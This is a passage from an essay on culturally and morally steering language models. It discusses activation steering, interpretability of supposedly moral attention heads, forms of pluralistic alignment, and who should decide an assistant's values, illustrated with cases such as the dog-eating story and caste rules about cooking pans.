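A bigger difficulty is that steering a model along one scale also shifted it 72% to 81% as far along the other. Dang and colleagues point out that the two scales are also correlated among real countries, at 0.47, so the model may have learned a true fact about the world, but the link is still a problem for a developer who wants to change only one. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues strengthened single moral concerns, the models' political ideology shifted too, in line with the known link between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity. A developer who strengthened a model's respect for elders might therefore also change its views on taxes.

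A single direction may also be too simple to represent a whole country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) suggests that one fixed vector is a poor match for a target with six attributes, and proposes adjusting the model separately for each scenario. Post-training is a further complication. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compared how steering directions for different values are arranged with how those values relate in people. The match was closer in larger and newer families of models, but weaker after instruction tuning, the kind of post-training that most assistants get.

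### Moral content or the word "morally"

Researchers who steer a model also assume that they have labelled the right part of it. A component that becomes active on "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might be responding to the moral question, to any judgement of conduct, or just to the last word. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (November 2026) separated these possibilities in 14 models.

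The study used pairs of phrases that differ by a word or two. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve a nonmoral standard, such as a guest greeting or avoiding the host at a party, or a camper inspecting or forgetting the tent. A third kind contains no conduct to judge, only things like a good or bad harvest. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. Each phrase appeared in two versions, one ending in "is morally" and the other in only "is".

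The researchers tested attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase, and measured how much the answer changed. In each model they had already found ten heads that seemed to be involved in moral judgment. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the change for manners, prudence, taste and evidence as for morality, with a ratio of 1.00 when the word "morally" was included and 0.90 when it wasn't. Removing the ten heads reduced the model's preference for the better phrase by roughly a fifth to a quarter. The reduction was at least as large when the phrase was about a party as when it was about a crying child.

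They also tested "features", patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's activations. The features that had looked moral mostly responded to the cue word "morally". These features were 70% to 99% as active on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on real moral phrases, and nearly inactive on moral phrases that lacked the word.

The models do hold information about which standard applies. For 81% to 92% of the phrases, they gave the highest probability to the standard the raters had chosen when they completed "is a matter of". But this information has little influence on the verdict. Removing the direction that carried it weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested this way.

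Liga and colleagues used short English phrases and models with at most 14 billion parameters, so a leading assistant in conversation may work differently. Their result is still discouraging for the case of the refused plate. A developer might want the assistant to treat the refusal as discourteous without calling the young man a wrongdoer, or might want the reverse for users who see it as a moral matter. But strengthening the heads that produce moral verdicts would probably also strengthen the assistant's verdicts on manners, tents and murals. The categories also depend on who the raters were. They saw greeting one's host as hardly a moral matter, but the people Shweder interviewed in Bhubaneswar might have disagreed.

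### Three ways to be pluralist

Even a developer with perfect control over a model's answers would have to decide how it should serve people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three options. The model can present the whole range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), faithfully adopt whatever perspective the user requests (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a particular population does (distributional pluralism).

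One of Haidt's stories shows how different these are. A user writes: "A car killed our dog this morning. My brother wants to cook him and eat him, and nobody else will ever know. Would that be wrong?"

An Overton reply would tell the user that some people see nothing wrong because the dog is dead and nobody suffers, while others think eating a companion degrades both the dog and the family. It might add that the meat could be unsafe. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and requiring a minimum level of support. Only 7% of Haidt's Philadelphia students thought the meal was wrong everywhere, so polling them with a 10% threshold would exclude that view. Polling the poorer Recife adults with the same threshold would keep it.

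The format is also less neutral than it looks, because setting the two views side by side as reasonable options treats the question as one each family may decide for itself. That is much closer to the students' position than to the view that eating the dog is wrong in every country and that people who disagree are mistaken. Sorensen and colleagues worry about the opposite error, in which a model gives weak views the same standing as strong ones, and they suggest stating how much support each answer has. The user would then learn what people think, but not whether the people in Recife are right.

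*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural adaptation as a popular use of steerable pluralism. The user might add, "Answer as my grandmother in Recife would," and a good reply would then say that it is wrong, and why, in terms she would recognise. "Answer as a Brazilian" would be too vague here, because richer and poorer Brazilians disagreed so much. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a model can change its answer in response to a requested perspective without representing that perspective faithfully, as happened with many of the nationality personas.

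Distributional pluralism has a simple definition:

probability that the model gives an answer ≈ share of the population that gives it

A model matched to the poorer Recife adults would call the meal wrong everywhere in 60 of 100 conversations, and one matched to the Philadelphia students would do so in 7. If the target population were half from each group, the figure would be about 34. A researcher simulating a survey wants this variation, but it makes advice depend on chance, because two sisters who asked about the same dog could get opposite answers. The model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that ordinary post-training makes models worse at matching the spread of opinion in a population. This fits the way post-training can make a model give the view of a moderate majority of raters almost every time.

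The first two forms, then, are the serious candidates for advice, and developers can train models for both. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained one small model to present several perspectives by itself. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their outputs.

Neither form guarantees that a model will notice a moral disagreement the user hasn't raised. The user above asked whether the meal would be wrong. If she had asked only how long to roast a 20-kilogram animal and mentioned the dog's name in passing, the model would have had to recognise that people disagree about eating the dog before it could offer a range of views, and she would have had no reason to request her grandmother's perspective. Sorensen and colleagues' definitions all assume that the user has already asked the relevant question,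 so a model could satisfy any of them without ever raising the moral issue itself.

### Who should choose

At present, developers mainly make the choice, partly in public documents. In 2023, Anthropic's list of principles for Claude included choosing the reply least likely to offend a non-Western audience. The constitution that replaced the list in January 2026 relies less on single rules. It directs Claude to act in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, instructs them to give relevant context on most moral questions, including how cultures differ, without taking a stance. They should, however, say plainly that clear violations of human rights are wrong.

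Both companies therefore favour something like Overton pluralism with limits. The case for leaving the decision with them is that they can test a change, are answerable for the result, and publish principles that outsiders can criticise. But none of the principles quoted here determines how an assistant should respond in the example of the refused plate. An assistant that follows the 2023 principle has to predict whom a reply would offend, and one that gives context on moral questions has to recognise that a moral question has come up. These are the two things models do worst when no one prompts them. The written principles probably matter less here than the examples and ratings developers use to apply them, and developers seldom publish those in full.

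Developers have also asked the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, training on publicly sourced principles of this kind reduced bias on nine social dimensions and left general knowledge almost unchanged. Everyone who took part was American, so the principles came from the public of one country instead of from a company. In 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the preferences of more than 1,000 people around the world. Spread evenly over 50 countries, that wider group would include about 20 people from each, too few to reveal a disagreement like the one within Recife. Voting also tends to serve majorities over the people they find disgusting, who are usually few.

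Leaving the choice to users avoids asking anyone to speak for a nation. OpinionGPT, an earlier research system, had eleven corrections for different political, regional, age and gender groups, and let the user pick one. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds a steering vector for each value in a standard psychological list, then adds the ones in an individual's profile. Letting users choose respects people who differ from their neighbours, but it works less well when a problem involves other people. The young man at the dinner would probably choose an assistant that shares his view of the plate, and the grandmother, whose feelings are at stake, would have no say. He also can't ask it to consider something he has never noticed.

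Governments also have an interest in which pattern an assistant learns. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for instance, require services to uphold "core socialist values". A state can claim to act for a whole people and can enforce its decision on foreign companies, which a village or a religious minority can't do. That power calls for care because officials are among the people whose conduct most often deserves indignation. A government that sets an assistant's pattern could have it express indignation at insults to elders but not at a stolen election.

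Communities can instead build their own models, as SpeakLeash, an open-source initiative for Polish language technology, did with Bielik. A local developer chooses the text, the raters and the principles, so we might expect the model to learn a local pattern. Czolgowski and Iyasele checked this before any fine-tuning. Their survey data didn't include Poland, so they used Slovakia as the nearest substitute. Lower figures mean a closer match.

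| Model | Chinese groups | Slovak groups | American groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model was closest to the people of its own country, and the Chinese model was further from Chinese opinion than either foreign one. Part of this comes from the method. Chinese answers cluster at the bottom of the scale, so low guesses match them easily, while American answers are spread out and hard to match. Gemma answered 7 for almost everybody. A single question about God also can't show whose pattern of shame a model has learned. The table does show that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to whose opinions its model will match, and Qwen's result makes sense if its post-training rewarded politely moderate answers about religion. A community that wants a model to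 reflect its own pattern would have to test for it, ideally on events its members care about.

### The pan and the person who touches it

The most serious objection to adapting models to a culture is that its disgust and indignation often fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Indian text that teaches a model why a vegetarian mother-in-law guards her pan will also contain disgust at people of lower castes who touch it. One of the ten survey items behind Dang and colleagues' scales is whether homosexuality is ever justifiable, and moving a model towards a country where most people say never may move it towards that answer. Because the two scales shift together, this could happen even if a developer only wanted the model to take religion and parental authority more seriously, though the researchers did not report the effect on that item separately. They warn that the same technique can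 push a model away from a culture as easily as towards it.

One reply is to separate noticing a reaction from sharing it or moralising from it. An assistant can know that a gay man's relatives may react with disgust, and help him prepare for the visit, without being disgusted or advising him to stay away. The colleague could use the same sort of help with the grandmother. This works for many requests, but a warning can also help enforce the prejudice it describes. If an assistant told every host in a town that some guests might object to a lower-caste cook, and said nothing else, it would help keep such cooks out of the town's kitchens.

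The two pans need different treatment, and one reason is Herman's demand that everyone be treated as an end. The mother-in-law's rule concerns what she eats and has little effect on others, while the caste rule marks a person as dirty. A developer could use local knowledge for the first kind of rule and refuse to apply the second. Sorensen and colleagues have this kind of refusal in mind when they say that some attributes should be off limits for steering, though they admit that the choice of attributes will be somewhat arbitrary.

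Critics could reasonably object that applying Herman's demand imposes a single standard, and a Western one. The demand comes from Kant, the companies that would apply it are mostly American, and their record on shame suggests that they may mistake their own habits for neutral ones. But opposition to caste prejudice also comes from within India. B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into a caste that others treated as untouchable, chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, which abolished untouchability. A model that reproduced caste-based disgust in the name of Indian culture would favor the views of some Indians over those of others, and over Indian law.

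The same point counters much of the case for national adaptation. A country's average can describe nobody in it. If half of a population gives 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half gives 10, the average is 5.5. The citizen profiles that Dang and colleagues wrote for their models used the verbal answer closest to the national average, so in that country the profile would describe a moderate who doesn't exist. They acknowledge that national averages overlook subcultures and individual differences. The Brazilian results suggest that smaller groups help, but even one household can include both the widow who is forbidden fish and the relatives who forbid it, so no group is small enough to remove the problem.

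If the widow asks for a fish recipe, an assistant with a uniform standard gives her one. An assistant that had adopted the majority view in Bhubaneswar might refuse or scold her. It seems better to give her the recipe and, if she has said her in-laws will be at the table, to mention that they may take it badly. That reply uses local knowledge to help her and leaves her free to decide that the rule is right. No reply, including silence, would be neutral, because some of her neighbours think she has no such freedom.

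### Flanagan on better and worse anger

The philosopher Owen Flanagan argues in *How to Do Things with Emotions* (2021) that people can also improve existing patterns. In his view, emotions such as anger and shame are things people do, following scripts they learn from their culture, and a script can be bad. He thinks that Americans and others like them are too ready to be angry and too suspicious of shame. He objects most to anger that seeks revenge or passes one's own pain on to someone else. He defends shame that protects values such as honesty, kindness and courage, and he thinks other societies can show how to do both emotions better.

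Boiger and Mesquita claim that Americans and Japanese people arrange their lives to have more of the emotions they approve of. If people partly produce their emotional habits, they can also be asked to justify them. This counts against the idea that respecting a culture means copying its anger and shame unchanged, and equally against keeping a Western default just because it is already there. An assistant that treats all shame as damage to self-esteem has taken one side of a dispute, and on Flanagan's view it is the weaker side.

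Critics can reply that people without power often use anger to make others listen, and that calls for more shame have usually been aimed at women and the poor. In the film dialogue that Rai and colleagues studied, women's shame was mostly about sex, which gives the reply some support. Flanagan's distinction between kinds of anger and shame answers part of this objection. A lower-caste cook's anger at being kept out of a kitchen doesn't have to aim at revenge, and shame about her birth protects none of the values on his list. The distinction is harder to apply to the niece, because her indignation defends her aunt but might also be meant to make a young man uncomfortable.

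He also says more about whether a pattern should change than about who may change it. People usually revise such habits by arguing with relatives, reading novels or living abroad, and they can refuse to change. A developer that trains a model towards the "composed empathy" Anthropic has proposed would revise the script for users in many countries at once, most of whom would never learn that anyone had made a choice. If the developer published the intended pattern, with examples such as what the assistant should say about a refused plate, the niece and the colleague could at least object to it.
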